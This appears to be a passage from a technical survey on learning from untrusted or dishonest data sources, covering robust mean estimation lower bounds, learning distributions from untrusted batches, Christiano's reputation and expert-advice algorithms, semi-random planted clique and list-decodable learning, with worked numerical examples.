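The loss of accuracy disappears if the liars can only add reports to a random sample of honest ones. In this setting, known as Huber's contamination model, a fast algorithm achieves an error of order ε. The lower bound applies only if the liars can also remove honest reports of their choosing. Huber's model therefore covers an attacker who opens new accounts but not one who takes over selected honest accounts.

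### Honest data that need not be Gaussian

If the honest data are assumed only to have bounded variance in every direction, the best possible error is of order √ε, where ε is the fraction of users who lie. Fast algorithms achieve this. When 1 per cent of users lie, √ε is 0.1. If the p-th moments are also bounded, which limits how often extreme values occur, an error of order ε^(1−1/p) is possible in principle. For p = 4 and the same 1 per cent of users, that is about 0.03.

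When Hopkins and Li (2019) examined this case in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, no known fast algorithm had an error below order √ε. Fast algorithms did achieve the smaller error under the stronger condition that a short sum-of-squares proof shows the moments are bounded. Such proofs exist for many natural distributions, including those with independent, well-behaved coordinates.

A statistical query bound can't explain this gap, because it counts queries but not the time spent between or after them. A simple algorithm needs only polynomially many queries, but then spends exponential time working out the answer from the replies.

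Hopkins and Li therefore used reductions from the small-set expansion problem. The task is to tell whether a graph has some small set of vertices, such as 1 per cent of them, with almost all its edges inside the set, or whether every set of that size sends almost all its edges outside. The small-set expansion hypothesis is that telling these cases apart is NP-hard for small enough sets. A set with almost all its edges inside resembles a ring of accounts that deal mainly with one another. Unlike planted clique, small-set expansion is a worst-case problem.

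To beat √ε, existing algorithms check that the data they have kept have small moments. Hopkins and Li's first results concern this check. They proved that, under the hypothesis, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish data whose fourth moment is very large in some direction from data whose first 100 moments all behave like a Gaussian's. This rules out extending the current approach to all distributions with bounded moments, but a different approach might avoid the check.

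Another result applies to every fast algorithm but needs a stronger assumption. Data are called resilient if discarding any fraction ε of them moves their average by at most σ. For such data, an error of order σ is possible in principle. Hopkins and Li showed that a fast algorithm that used resilience to achieve an error substantially below √ε would refute a "unique" version of the hypothesis, in which the graph contains essentially one such set or none.

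The reduction gives each vertex a list of numbers, chosen so that a set with few outgoing edges becomes a cluster far from the overall average. If the cluster exists, its members are treated as the liars, and an accurate estimator has to return the average of the remaining lists, which is about √ε away from the overall average. If there is no cluster, it has to return the overall average. An estimator with error well below √ε can therefore be used to tell whether the graph contains such a set. The set has to be unique because the remaining data would not be resilient if it contained a second cluster.

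Hopkins and Li call the unique version nonstandard and treat the theorem as a barrier to improving existing algorithms. The theorem is weaker evidence than a reduction from planted clique, because far fewer researchers have tried to refute its assumption.

### When only 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter

The gap can also appear in the amount of data. Suppose a learner must estimate d = 10,000 averages and knows that only k = 100 of them differ from zero, but not which ones. With honest Gaussian data, it can simply average each coordinate and keep the 100 largest results. This takes about k log d samples, which is 100 × 9.2, or about 900.

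Dishonest users can spoil this method by shifting the same 100 coordinates, each by an amount too small to notice on its own. Estimating each coordinate separately then gives an error about √k, or 10, times larger than necessary. To detect the attack, the learner has to find a set of 100 coordinates in which the data vary too much along some combined direction, and there are about 10^242 possible sets to consider. With unlimited computation, the learner would still need only about 900 samples, so dishonest users don't increase the amount of data required in principle.

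Finding a direction of this kind is called sparse principal component analysis, and Kunisky and Mao list it among the problems linked to planted clique. Fast algorithms replace the search with a semidefinite program, which also allows many directions that involve more than 100 coordinates. Honest data look normal in all of these directions only once there are about k² samples, or 10,000 for k = 100. Published guarantees multiply this number by a factor of log d.

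The example is at the edge of the range where the gap exists. Methods that ignore sparsity also need about d = 10,000 samples, so knowing that only 100 coordinates matter doesn't help a fast algorithm. The lower bounds apply when k is well below √d. With 30 relevant coordinates, the gap is between about 280 samples and 900.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms using substantially fewer than k² samples need more than polynomial time. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, extended this to all fast algorithms by a reduction from a variant of planted clique. If τ is the error the learner is aiming for, no fast algorithm succeeds with many fewer samples than

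$$\frac{k^2\varepsilon^2}{\tau^4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. When τ is close to ε, the smallest achievable error, this becomes k²/ε², which matches the best algorithms. The number needed in principle is about k log d/ε², so the gap in k remains.

The variant is called secret-leakage planted clique because it reveals a little about where the clique is. In one form, the vertices are divided into k equal groups that everyone can see, and the clique has exactly one member in each. For a ring of 50 among 10,000 accounts, this is like knowing that each of 50 batches of 200 accounts contains exactly one ring member, which reduces the number of possible rings from about 10^135 to 10^115. The form used for sparse averages has two sets of vertices, like accounts and products, and one set is divided into such groups.

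Brennan and Bresler needed the extra information because a simpler reduction fails. That reduction would turn a graph with a clique into honest samples with a sparse average, then deliberately corrupt some of them. Whoever ran it would know which samples were corrupt and could tell the learner, leaving only the easy problem without liars. The corruption therefore has to come from the hidden clique itself, and the known groups make it possible to transform the graph so that it does.

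They conjecture that the leaked information doesn't help fast algorithms as long as the clique is smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. Low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms fail on these variants too. It was an open problem in 2020 whether the ordinary planted clique conjecture implies the new one, so the k² bound has somewhat less support than results based on the ordinary conjecture.

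The k² sample requirement was still in place in September 2026, when *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) reduced only the running time. When k is very small compared with d, its algorithm takes about d² steps, while earlier methods based on semidefinite programs took at least d⁴. For 10,000 coordinates, that is about 10⁸ steps instead of at least 10¹⁶.

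Iakovidis and Pensia also found a mistake in earlier proofs that the semidefinite method works for all subgaussian data, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. The proofs used an inequality that doesn't hold for all such data. Iakovidis and Pensia supplied a correct proof of the guarantee, which had previously been established only for Gaussian data.

### Learning from untrusted batches

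*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced a problem that at first seemed to have a much larger gap. Suppose a marketplace wants to know what share of purchases goes to each of 200 products. Each user reports a batch of m purchases, and a fraction ε of the users make theirs up after seeing everyone else's. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the products' estimated and true shares.

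If each user reported only one purchase, the error would be of order ε however many users took part. Batches help because a liar has to make a whole batch look plausible. Suppose half of honest purchases are electronics. In an honest batch of 100 purchases, the electronics share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If 10 per cent of users report only electronics, they raise the overall share from 50 to 55 per cent, but each of their batches is 10 standard deviations from the honest average. If they stay within one standard deviation by reporting 55 per cent electronics, they raise the overall share by only half a point.

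Qiao and Valiant proved that when all honest users have the same distribution, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε/√(2m), even with infinitely many batches. With 10 per cent liars (ε = 0.1) and batches of 100 (m = 100), this limit is 0.007. They also gave two algorithms that achieve an error of this order when ε is below about one in 900, but both take exponential time.

The first algorithm estimates the share of every possible set of products, such as "electronics" or "products 3, 17 and 120", because liars could make small changes to many products' shares that matter only when added together. Estimating one set's share is easy, but 200 products have about 10^60 sets. The second algorithm approximates a table of how often each possible batch occurs. It takes time exponential in the batch size and needs a similarly large number of batches. Qiao and Valiant pointed out that fast algorithms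 for related approximation problems would find planted cliques smaller than √n, and asked whether a similar barrier existed here.

Two groups independently showed in 2019 that efficient algorithms can learn accurately even when some batches are dishonest. In *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/m) and proved that it works when up to 40 per cent of the batches are dishonest. It needs about as many batches as learning from honest users.

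Their algorithm relies on the fact that if a set of products has a true share of p, its share in honest batches has a variance of p(1−p)/m. The learner can predict the variance from the average share and compare it with the variance it observes. In the example, suppose 10 per cent of users send batches containing 70 per cent electronics. The average rises from 50 to 52 per cent, so the predicted variance stays at about 25 squared percentage points, but the observed variance jumps to about 58. The learner needs this comparison because sets with shares near one half vary more than others even when everyone is honest, so a large variance alone is not evidence of dishonesty.

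If the liars report 55 per cent, the observed variance is still about 25, so the algorithm's test does not detect them, but they move the estimate by only half a point.

The learner still has to find the set with the largest discrepancy among 10^60 candidates. This amounts to maximising a quadratic expression whose variables are all +1 or −1. A semidefinite program followed by random rounding finds a set with at least 56 per cent of the largest possible discrepancy. This approximation is enough because, if the discrepancy found is small, the largest one is less than twice as big, so the error bound worsens only by a constant factor.

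When the discrepancy is large, the algorithm deletes batches at random, favouring those that deviate most on that set. Each deleted batch has at least a 95 per cent chance of being dishonest. The algorithm repeats the search until no large discrepancy remains. If 10 per cent of the batches are dishonest, it almost certainly deletes at most one in 60 of the honest ones.

In both the batch and sparse-average problems, the learner has to search an exponentially large family of directions, and a semidefinite program replaces that search. The replacement loses only a constant factor for batches, but for sparse averages it raises the number of samples from about k log d to about k². This difference explains why batches are tractable while sparse averages seem not to be.

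In simulations with 200 products and batches of 1,000, Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. It estimated the distribution accurately even when 49 per cent of the batches were dishonest. Lies at an intermediate distance from the truth did the most damage, since more extreme ones were easy to detect and more cautious ones did little harm.

*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gives the other solution, which uses sum-of-squares programs to check higher moments as well as the variance. For any fixed t of at least 4, the algorithm runs in polynomial time with an error of order ε^(1−1/t)·√(t/m). Matching Jain and Orlitsky's error requires t of about log(1/ε), which makes the running time quasi-polynomial.

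Their method can also use knowledge about the shape of the distribution, for example that demand falls smoothly as the price rises. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) combines this knowledge with Jain and Orlitsky's variance test to get a polynomial-time algorithm. If s polynomial pieces of degree r describe the distribution, the number of batches needed grows with (sr)² and only slightly with the number of products. In principle, a number proportional to sr might be enough. A concurrent algorithm by Jain and Orlitsky achieves that growth in sr, but it needs more batches as the batch size or the required accuracy increases. As of 2020, nobody had shown that this remaining difference was unavoidable.

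### The remaining gap for batches

Jain and Orlitsky's error is larger than the best possible by a factor of about √(log(1/ε)), where ε is the fraction of users who lie. This factor is 1.5 when 10 per cent of users lie. In October 2026, Kamath, Majid and colleagues gave evidence in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* that fast algorithms can't remove it. They proved that, for batches larger than about log(1/ε), any statistical query algorithm with a smaller order of error must either make a number of queries exponential in the square root of the number of products or receive answers more precise than any fixed polynomial number of samples can provide.

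The same work gives a new polynomial-time algorithm with the √(log(1/ε)) factor. The algorithm requires the difference between the observed and predicted covariance matrices to lie below a diagonal matrix whose entries have a small sum. This condition limits the excess variance of all sets of products at once, so the algorithm doesn't need to check each set separately.

Kamath and colleagues also use the condition to protect privacy. They count how many batches the learner would have to discard for the rest to satisfy the condition. Replacing one person's batch changes this count by at most one, so a randomised algorithm based on the count can hide any individual's entire contribution. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, satisfies the strictest standard form of differential privacy, and needs the fewest possible users, up to logarithmic factors.

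Differences among honest users can reduce accuracy more than liars do. If each honest user's distribution may differ from the common one by up to η, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound on the error becomes 2η + ε/√(2m). With η = 0.05, 10 per cent liars (ε = 0.1) and batches of 100 (m = 100), honest variation contributes 0.1 to this bound and the liars contribute 0.007. Larger batches reduce only the liars' contribution.

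## Algorithms that protect honest users without identifying them

Christiano's algorithms judge advice separately for each user, by that user's own reports, without producing a list of dishonest users. A dishonest user can therefore mislead others only while the evidence is still ambiguous. This approach takes little computing time and gives regret of the best possible order when the task is to choose among a fixed list of policies. The known guarantee is weaker, and the computation much heavier, for deciding who should deal with whom.

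### One copy of each expert for every group

Christiano's 2016 paper studies a setting with N users and M experts. The active user sees every expert's loss, a number between −1 and 1. Users share these losses on a public bulletin board, where dishonest users may post anything.

The brute-force method makes a copy of each expert for every possible honest set and relies on algorithms for "specialists", experts who sometimes offer no advice. These algorithms guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as each specialist over the rounds in which that specialist gave advice. H's best expert has a copy that gives advice in exactly H's rounds, so the learner does nearly as well as that expert over those rounds.

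With 1,000 users and 1,000 experts, there are about 10^304 copies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 700. If each user makes 100 decisions, there are T = 100,000 rounds in total, and the regret is about √(700 × 100,000), or 8,400. If 900 of the users are honest, that is about 9 per honest user.

### Learning which users each expert should advise

Christiano's algorithm avoids tracking all these copies by keeping one copy of each expert and learning which users that expert should advise. For each pair of an expert and a user, a small learner chooses either "advise" or "stay out". In the example, a million small learners replace the 10^304 copies.

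When a user is active, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. For each expert, look up z, the strength with which that expert currently advises this user. Every z starts at 1/2.
2. Multiply each expert's overall weight by its z and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The user follows an expert drawn at random with these probabilities.
3. Once the losses are on the board, compute the average loss of this mixture of experts.
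4. Raise an expert's z for this user if the expert's loss was below the average, and lower it if the loss was above.
5. Update the expert's overall weight, using its own loss for the share z and the mixture's average loss for the remaining 1 − z. An expert that stays out completely keeps its weight unchanged.

Suppose one expert always recommends the merchant who pays for reviews. The paid accounts report excellent results, which raises the expert's overall weight and its z for those accounts. Suppose also that for one honest buyer, this expert's advice is 0.4 worse than the average in every round. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expert's z for this buyer falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent over 100 rounds.

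### The two inequalities behind the regret bound

Let r_t(x) be the mixture's average loss in round t minus the loss of expert x. This is the expert's lead, and it is positive when x would have been the better choice. Christiano proves two lemmas about it, which hold for every expert x and every set of users H:

$$\sum_{t\in R_H} r_t(x)\;\le\;\sum_{t} z_t(x)\,r_t(x)\;+\;O\big(\sqrt{TN}\big)$$

$$\sum_{t} z_t(x)\,r_t(x)\;\le\;O\big(\sqrt{T\log M}\big)$$

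The left side of the first inequality is H's regret relative to expert x. The sum on the right side is the lead that x built up in the rounds where it gave advice, with each round weighted in proportion to z.

The first inequality holds because the small learners do nearly as well as any fixed rule that advises only the members of H. Each small learner chooses between two options over about T/N rounds, so its regret is of order √(T/N). In the example, that is 10 per learner, or 10,000 for all 1,000 users.

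The second inequality holds because an expert cannot keep increasing its lead over a mixture that keeps shifting towards it. Each expert starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and at the learning rate Christiano uses, each unit of lead multiplies the weight by about 1.008. A lead of about 830 would raise the weight to 1. The mixture would then consist of that expert alone, so the expert's lead could not grow any further.

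Adding the two inequalities gives regret of order √(T(log M + N)), which is about 10,000 in the example, or 11 per honest user. The set H appears only in a comparison that the algorithm doesn't make, so a single run satisfies the bound for all 2^N possible sets.

### What 1,000 users lose

Nearly all of that regret comes from the first inequality, which adds regret for every user because every z starts at 1/2, as if half of the users were dishonest. Christiano's full algorithm learns the actual proportion.

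The full algorithm also corrects a weakness that dishonest users could exploit. Suppose they report that an expert's advice is alternately one unit better and one unit worse than the mixture. On average the expert loses nothing by advising them, so it continues. But with a learning rate of 0.1, each pair of reports multiplies its weight by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so the weight slowly shrinks and a good expert has less influence on the advice honest users get. To prevent this, the algorithm penalizes such fluctuations, which leads the expert not to advise the dishonest users.

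If a fraction δ of the users are dishonest, with δ below one half, and each user makes k decisions, the regret per honest user is of order

$$\sqrt{k\left(\frac{\log M}{|H|}+\delta\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

The first term accounts for finding the best expert, a task the honest users share, and the second accounts for not knowing who is honest. When honest users are a minority, log(1/(1−δ)) replaces the second term. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 users with 1,000 experts and 100 decisions each, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

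| Honest users out of 1,000 | Each user learns alone | Honest users known in advance | Christiano's full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 26 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 900 | 26 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 26 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 10 | 26 | 8.3 | 23 |

With 900 honest users, pooling reduces the regret per user from 26 to 4.9, or to 6.1 under a less simplified version of the bound. Honest users do better than they would alone even when nine users in ten are dishonest.

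Adding users doesn't reduce the regret of 4.9 by much. With 100,000 users, 90 per cent of them honest, the regret would be 0.09 if the honest users knew one another, but it is still 4.8 with the algorithm. The number of dishonest users grows in proportion to the community, and each of them adds to the honest users' regret.

The same bound covers honest users with different tastes, even if the algorithm isn't told that they fall into groups. If all 1,000 users are honest but form five groups, each with its own best expert, the regret relative to those five experts is of order √(T(5 log M + N log 5)), or about 13 per user. The 5 log M term comes from finding the best expert for each group, and the N log 5 term comes from finding which of the five experts suits each user.

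Christiano's thesis gives a variant in which every expert starts by advising everyone at full strength, so only the dishonest users require a change. The regret is of order √(T(d + log M)), where d is the number of dishonest users. In the main example, this comes to 3.6 per honest user if the learning rate is tuned to d. However, T includes the dishonest users' rounds, so the bound would rise to 12 if each of the 100 dishonest accounts posted 10,000 reports instead of 100. Another version in the thesis starts each z at the expected share of honest users. Its bound is 6.1, and extra reports from the same accounts don't raise it because it counts only honest rounds.

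The thesis also extends the method to the case where a user reports only the loss of the action taken. The algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action, which makes the estimate correct on average but noisy. With A possible actions, the regret is of order √(AT(N + log M)). In the example, this is about 16 per honest user for two actions, compared with 37 for users who learn alone. For 100 actions it is 111, which exceeds the number of decisions and so guarantees nothing, as expected from the lower bound for bandit problems with many arms.

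### Deciding who should deal with whom

In many markets, people need to judge each merchant separately instead of finding one good policy. Christiano's work on reputation systems, first circulated in 2014 and published in 2016, models this as a series of proposed deals. As in the coin-toss lower bound, the protocol decides whether each deal goes ahead, and the benchmark is what the buyers in H would have gained by dealing only with the merchants in H. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and nobody learns the payoff a refused deal would have had.

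According to Christiano's abstract, the guarantee holds even when a large majority of users are malicious and when merchants' quality changes over time.

The expert method is too slow here because it would need a separate weight for every policy. A policy is now a set of acceptable merchants, and 1,000 merchants have 2^1000 such sets. Online local learning, the semidefinite program with a log-determinant term, can handle that many possibilities by assigning labels to individual users and merchants. The obvious way to use it is to label everyone "in" or "out", allow a deal when both parties are "in", and maximise the total payoff.

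As in the expert model, paid accounts can distort the total. Suppose a merchant cheats 100 honest buyers, who lose 0.5 each, while 60 paid accounts each report a gain of 1. Letting everyone deal with the merchant gives a total of 60 − 50 = 10, more than the 0 from excluding the merchant. A learner that matches the best labelling's total can therefore send all the honest buyers to the merchant.

### From labels to changes in the current strategy

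Christiano's thesis solves this by using labels to describe a change to whatever the protocol is currently doing. For a group H, the members get the label −1 and everyone else gets 0. The change has three parts:

- If the buyer and the merchant are both in H, the deal goes ahead.
- If the buyer is in H and the merchant is not, the deal doesn't go ahead.
- If the buyer is not in H, the current decision stands.

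A third label, +1, describes the corresponding change for members who appear second in a pair, which matters when both members are users whose losses count.

A change of this kind affects only the rounds in which a member of H is the buyer, so it changes the total payoff of all users by the same amount as it changes the payoff of H. In the example, the change "honest buyers refuse this merchant" raises the total from 10 to 60, and all of that gain goes to honest buyers. The paid accounts' reports do not affect the change's score, because the change does not alter their deals.

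In each round, local learning produces probabilities for the pairs of labels that the buyer and the merchant might have. Let J be the total probability of the pairs that mean "deal", and C the total probability of the pairs that mean "refuse". If the deal currently goes ahead with probability q, applying the proposed change turns q into

$$J+(1-J-C)\,q$$

The protocol chooses the one value of q that this formula leaves unchanged, which is called a fixed point:

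$$q^{*}=\frac{J}{J+C}$$

For example, if J is 0.3 and C is 0.1, q* is 0.75. Applying the change gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75, which is 0.75 again.

This choice protects every group at once. The algorithm scores a change by how much it would have added to the total payoff. At the fixed point, the algorithm's own proposed changes have no effect, so they score zero in every round. Local learning guarantees that no fixed labelling would have scored much more than these proposals, so no group's change would have added much more than zero. H's regret is exactly the amount that the change for H would have added, so it is not much more than zero either.

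Christiano's earlier protocol made the same kinds of change, but gradually. It kept a table of the probability of a deal for every pair of users, started every entry at 1, and moved the entries slightly towards J/(J+C) in each round. The proof had to show that the entries stayed close to J/(J+C) as that value changed. Using the fixed point directly makes that part of the proof unnecessary.

### The gap between the cube root and the square root

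Both versions have regret of order ∛(NT²), while the lower bound is of order √(NT). If each user takes part in about k deals, the regret per user is of order k^(2/3), compared with k^(1/2) for the lower bound.

| Deals per user | Guaranteed regret per user | Lower bound per user | Guaranteed average per deal | Lower bound per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
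| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The cube root arises because the payoffs of refused deals are never observed. To reveal the payoffs of deals it would otherwise refuse, the protocol in the thesis lets every deal go ahead with probability at least η. These trial deals add up to about ηT of regret in total. The protocol also divides each observed payoff by the probability that the deal went ahead. Because that probability can be as low as η, the results are noisy and local learning has to adjust slowly, which adds regret of order N/η². Setting η to the cube root of N/T makes both terms equal to ∛(NT²).

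The gap remains only when the algorithm must run in polynomial time and can't see the payoffs of refused deals. With unlimited computing time, one could treat every set of merchants as an expert and apply the thesis's bandit algorithm for two actions. This gives regret of order √(NT), so the reports contain enough information and the lower bound doesn't explain the gap. If the payoffs of refused deals were visible, the protocol would need no trial deals, and the same semidefinite program would achieve √(NT) in polynomial time.

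There is not yet a fast version of local learning that handles unseen payoffs well. The existing analysis bounds regret using the largest payoff estimate that any pair of labels could receive, even if the algorithm would hardly ever choose that pair. Christiano sees no statistical obstacle to a better version and notes that it would reduce the filtering protocol's regret. In the 2014 paper, the limiting step was the proof that the table changes slowly, and he thought the bound could probably be improved to √(NT). The thesis removed that step but the cube root remained, so the step was not the only obstacle.

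For now, the gap comes from the known algorithms and their analysis. Nobody has derived it from planted clique or any other hardness assumption, so there is no particular reason to think that computational limits make it unavoidable.

### Favours and debts

The reputation system also covers deals in which two users gain different amounts. Christiano's main example is a community where people have chances to do one another favours. The giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains more than 1 on average, for example 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. If Alice has a chance to do Bob a favour and Bob reports that he got nothing, outsiders can't tell whether Alice failed to do it, Bob is lying, or the favour happened to be worth nothing.

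A user loses payoff each time she does someone a favour, so the protocol must track what others owe her. It gives each user a balance in a digital currency and transfers some of it from the receiver of a favour to the giver. In a simple version, one unit of payoff is worth one unit of currency. When users run out of currency, this version has to block deals between honest users, and manipulators can cause this deliberately by hoarding currency.

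Christiano's version uses the logarithm of the balance. It transfers enough currency that the payoff plus a multiple of the change in log balance is the same for both parties. A unit of currency is worth more to someone who has little left, so balances never reach zero and the protocol never blocks a deal for lack of funds. The payoffs of users who have run up large debts also count for less, which limits how much they can take from others.

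If a fraction α of the users are honest, the expected benefit of a favour is 1 + ε, and the largest possible benefit is ρ, the average honest user gains at least

$$\alpha\varepsilon k-O\!\left(\frac{\rho\,k^{2/3}}{\alpha}\right)$$

where k is the number of rounds divided by the number of users. Suppose half the users are honest. With the favour described above, ε is 0.5 and ρ is 3. If the hidden constant is 1, the guaranteed gain becomes positive only after k reaches about 14,000. With regret of order √(NT), it would take about 580. Christiano likewise estimated that better bounds could reduce the number of interactions needed per user from tens of thousands to hundreds. He added that the protocol might do better in practice than its worst-case guarantee.

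### Fake accounts, selfish reports and running time

The algorithms limit the damage per dishonest user, so an attacker who can easily open many accounts can still do a great deal of harm. Suppose 10,000 honest users each take part in 100 deals under the filtering protocol. If an attacker adds 90,000 equally active accounts, the bound on total regret rises from about 215,000 to 2.15 million, or 215 per honest user. An honest user can't lose more than 200 relative to the benchmark in 100 deals, so the bound no longer limits honest users' losses. The bound also counts every deal, including those that fake accounts make with one another.

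Fake accounts affect the expert algorithm less, because its regret grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of all users to honest ones. If 9,000 fake accounts join the 900 honest users in the earlier example, and everyone is equally active, the regret per honest user is about 16, still below the 26 each would incur alone. Making fake accounts harmless requires additional measures, such as entry fees or information about who knows whom.

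The second weakness is that the protocols assume honest reporting without rewarding it. In the expert model, users get nothing for posting their losses. When money changes hands, they can gain by lying. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.9 and the seller values it at 0.1. Both report their values, and the protocol splits the gain equally by setting the price halfway between them, at 0.5. A buyer who claims to value the item at 0.5 pays only 0.3. But if the true values are 0.55 and 0.45, and each party misstates its value by 0.1 in its own favor, the sale falls through and both lose their share of the gain.

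Christiano shows that no protocol can fully solve this. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states that when a self-interested buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, no scheme without outside money can make every worthwhile sale happen. A protocol that met Christiano's guarantee with selfish users would be a scheme of the kind the theorem rules out. The harm may be limited, since nobody will want to deal with users who understate their payoffs too much.

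The two methods differ greatly in running time. In the example with 1,000 users and 1,000 experts, the expert algorithm makes about 100 million small updates over all 100,000 rounds, which a laptop can handle easily. Memory becomes a problem at larger scales, because the algorithm stores a weight for each expert-user pair. With 100 million users and 10,000 experts, it would store a trillion weights. In 2016 Christiano left open whether storage proportional to N + M would be enough.

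The filtering protocol solves a semidefinite program in every round. With three labels for each of 10,000 users, the program's matrix has 900 million entries, and at 100 deals per user the protocol runs for a million rounds. In his thesis, Christiano proposes looking for a method based on random walks that would run in nearly linear time. EigenTrust, an older reputation system for file-sharing networks, already uses random walks and is much faster, but users can manipulate it.

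Both methods also assume that each report arrives before the next decision. If many deals happen at once, the filtering protocol's regret can grow in proportion to their number. Christiano suspected that regret could be made to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

### Learning one model from untrusted feedback

Recent work on untrusted human feedback usually has a different goal, which is to learn a single standard for what makes a reply good. Developers of language models ask people which of two replies is better and train the model on the answers. These people are judging on behalf of others.

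Christiano's algorithms no longer protect honest minorities when evaluators are truthful on some subjects and biased on others. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study this setting in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*. They state that if honest evaluators are a minority on some subject, an algorithm that relies on feedback alone will have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

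The construction in Ghasemi and Crowley's proof has a flaw. It compares two worlds, and in one of them the liars' scores equal the truth. All the evaluators therefore agree in that world and disagree in the other, so the learner can tell the two worlds apart. A small change repairs the argument. Suppose three of ten evaluators are honest, and three say that reply A is better while seven say B is. If A is better, the three who chose A are honest and the other seven are lying. If B is better, the three honest evaluators may be among the seven who chose B, along with four dishonest evaluators who happen to agree with them. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method of combining them can show which reply is better. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore add occasional checks against the truth.

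Christiano's guarantee holds even with a dishonest majority because the learner never has to settle such a dispute. It can recommend A to the users who report doing well with A, and B to the rest. A developer who trains one model for everyone has to choose between A and B.

Other work assumes a limit on how much the sources can lie. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources that each compare the learner's behaviour with a reference in each of K episodes. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences can add up to at most ω over all episodes. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order √(K/M) + ω, apart from logarithmic factors, and proves a lower bound of the same order.

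With 10,000 episodes, 100 sources and ω = 10, this is about 20. Treating all the answers as unbiased can lead to regret of order ω√K, or 1,000. But the limit ω has to hold for every source, so a single source that misreports by a fixed amount in every episode makes ω proportional to K. The guarantee then allows a loss in every episode, however many honest sources there are.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) instead assumes an attacker can arbitrarily change a fraction ε of a fixed dataset. It notes that earlier methods achieved error bounds of order √ε, or 0.1 when the attacker controls 1 per cent of the data. Because ε limits the share of data rather than the number of accounts, an attacker with a few very active accounts could exceed it. The version of Christiano's expert algorithm that counts only honest rounds avoids this weakness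 because its regret depends on the number of dishonest accounts, not on how much they post.

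## Algorithms that recover the honest group when outsiders act arbitrarily

Christiano's algorithms protect honest users without identifying them. Identifying them requires an extra assumption about how dishonest users behave. The semi-random planted clique model assumes that dishonest users can arrange their interactions with one another however they like, but that their interactions with honest users are random. Under this assumption, fast algorithms can produce a short list of candidate groups that includes the honest one. These algorithms work for honest groups almost as small as any algorithm could handle with unlimited computing time.

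### The semi-random model and decoy cliques

Feige and Kilian introduced the model in 2001. The version in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph in three steps:

1. Choose any k of the n vertices and draw every edge among them.
2. For each pair of a clique member and an outsider, toss a fair coin to decide whether they have an edge.
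3. Let an adversary who has seen all these tosses choose the edges among the outsiders.

In the earlier trader example, an edge means a deal went well. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 traders are honest. Whether their deals with outsiders go well is still a coin toss, but outsiders can now report anything about their deals with each other.

The simple tests fail if the outsiders report that all their deals with each other went well. Each outsider then has about 9,500 good deals, while an honest trader has about 5,500, so the 1,000 traders with the most good deals are all outsiders. The eigenvalue test also fails, because the honest group contributes a signal of about 500 and the outsiders' fake clique of 9,000 contributes about 4,500. According to Błasiok and colleagues, changing a number of edges proportional to k² is enough to break these tests, even if none of those edges touches the honest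 group. Looking for the largest clique fails too, because the outsiders can build a clique larger than the honest group.

Outsiders can also make decoys by splitting into nine groups of 1,000, reporting perfect dealings within each group, and deciding all other reports by coin toss. The graph then contains ten cliques of 1,000 that look alike, and no algorithm can identify the honest one, however much computation it uses.

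### Returning a list instead of one answer

When honest data are in the minority, a learner may still be able to give a short list of answers that includes a right one. Balcan and colleagues proposed this idea in 2008, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied it in *Learning from Untrusted Data* as list-decodable learning, a name taken from coding theory. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

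One application is estimating an average. Suppose a fraction α of the reports come from a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, and the other reports are arbitrary. Given enough reports, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returns a number of candidate averages proportional to 1/α. At least one of them has an error of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

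If a tenth of the reports are honest and σ is 1, there are about 10 candidates and the error is about 5.5, ignoring constants. The error doesn't grow with the number of quantities in each report, whereas a single honest report with 10,000 quantities can easily be 100 away from the average. If at least 51 per cent of the reports are honest, one candidate is enough.

The algorithm gives every report its own estimate of the average. Each estimate should be close to its report, but all of them must lie inside one ellipse, and a penalty keeps the ellipse small. Dishonest reports can affect the estimates for honest ones only by stretching the ellipse. The algorithm reduces the weight of reports that stretch it a lot and tries again. It then clusters the estimates and repeats the procedure within each cluster.

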